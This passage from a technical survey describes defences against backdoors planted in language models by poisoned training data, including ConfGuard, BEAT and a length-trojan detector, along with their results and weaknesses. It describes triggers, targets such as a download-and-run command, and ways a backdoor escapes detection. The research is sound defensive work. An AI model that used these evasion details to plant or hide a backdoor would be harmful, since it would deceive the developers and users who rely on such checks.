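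The method relies on how often the target sentence appears in training. With 10,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and three passes through the data, the model is trained on the attacker's sentence 3,000 times but on each clean reply only three times. It therefore predicts every word of the target with almost complete confidence. In an ordinary reply, its confidence drops wherever several words would fit.

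ConfGuard stops a reply when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three models. The target was a command that downloads and runs a program. The triggers included rare words, a sentence structure and the style of the Bible. The poisoning rate was 10%. Each cell below gives the share of triggered replies detected, then the share of clean replies wrongly flagged, both averaged over five attacks. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are sets of everyday reasoning questions, and UltraChat contains general conversations.

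| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepseek | 99.8%, 9.4% | 99.7%, 3.8% | 97.7%, 8.7% |
| Llama | 99.4%, 1.7% | 99.3%, 5.3% | 97.0%, 7.8% |
| Qwen | 99.7%, 1.4% | 98.8%, 6.0% | 94.1%, 18.6% |

The type of trigger made little difference to ConfGuard's detection rate, as expected of a method that examines only the reply. The check also added almost no delay, as the average reply took 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 without it.

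False alarms are a bigger problem. At a rate of 5%, a chat service would cut off one in every 20 ordinary replies, and triggered prompts are probably far rarer than that. Wang and colleagues suspect that the 18.6% for Qwen arose because its earlier training included the questions or similar ones, which would make it unusually confident about the answers. If so, any text that a model has memorized could also cause false alarms.

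ConfGuard relies on a fixed output even more than BAIT does. All the poisoned examples in these tests had the same target sentence, which had to be long enough to produce ten confident tokens. A target of five or six tokens could finish before the count reached ten. An attacker who uses many different replies also removes the repetition that makes the model confident.

The same sign can help defenders scan a model before use. Bhasin and colleagues start replies from selected tokens and look for long runs of high probability. They choose the tokens by comparing the suspect model with a clean one, so the defender needs a sufficiently similar clean model.

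### Targets that vary with the prompt

A defender who can guess what kind of change the attacker wants can search for a backdoor without knowing the exact reply. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) considers a backdoor that makes replies longer and therefore more expensive. The reply is different for every prompt, but its length is easy to measure. The defence builds a phrase token by token, keeps the candidates that lengthen replies most, and reports a backdoor if the best phrase lengthens them by more than a set amount. The defender then repairs the model by adding the recovered phrase to clean prompts and training it to give the normal replies, as in the repair step of Neural Cleanse.

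Replies to a jailbreak share no such measurable property, so Yi and colleagues' BEAT defence checks for a change in the model's refusals instead.

BEAT checks each prompt before the model answers it. The defender keeps a harmful request, called the probe, that the model reliably refuses. BEAT joins the incoming prompt to the probe and checks whether the model still refuses. The model still refuses if the prompt doesn't contain the trigger, even if the prompt is harmful. If the prompt contains the trigger, the backdoor switches off the refusals and the model starts to answer the probe. STRIP uses a similar idea when it blends an incoming image with clean ones.

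To measure the change, BEAT collects ten replies to the probe alone and ten to the probe joined with the prompt. It keeps only about the first ten words of each reply, since a refusal usually comes at the start. A small language model converts each opening into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average distance between the two sets of openings when they are paired as closely as possible, and a high score indicates a trigger. The defender doesn't need the model's weights or probabilities. The defender can also collect the replies to the probe alone in advance, and checking a prompt took 0.88 seconds.

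Yi and colleagues tested BEAT on backdoors planted by fine-tuning and by corrupting the human feedback that developers use to train models. Across these tests, BEAT's average ROC-AUC was 0.996, and it detected every triggered prompt when the false-alarm rate was set to 5%. When the number of poisoned examples fell from 50 to 10, the attack succeeded less often, but BEAT's ROC-AUC stayed above 0.99.

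A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to detect, because joining the prompt to the probe can change that structure. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.937 with one probe and rose to 0.965 when Yi and colleagues averaged the scores from three probes.

BEAT therefore works without a fixed target, but it still needs one consistent response, refusal, so it can only detect triggers that stop the model from refusing. A backdoor that adds security flaws to code in a particular year, or praises a politician, could leave refusals unchanged, in which case BEAT would not detect it.
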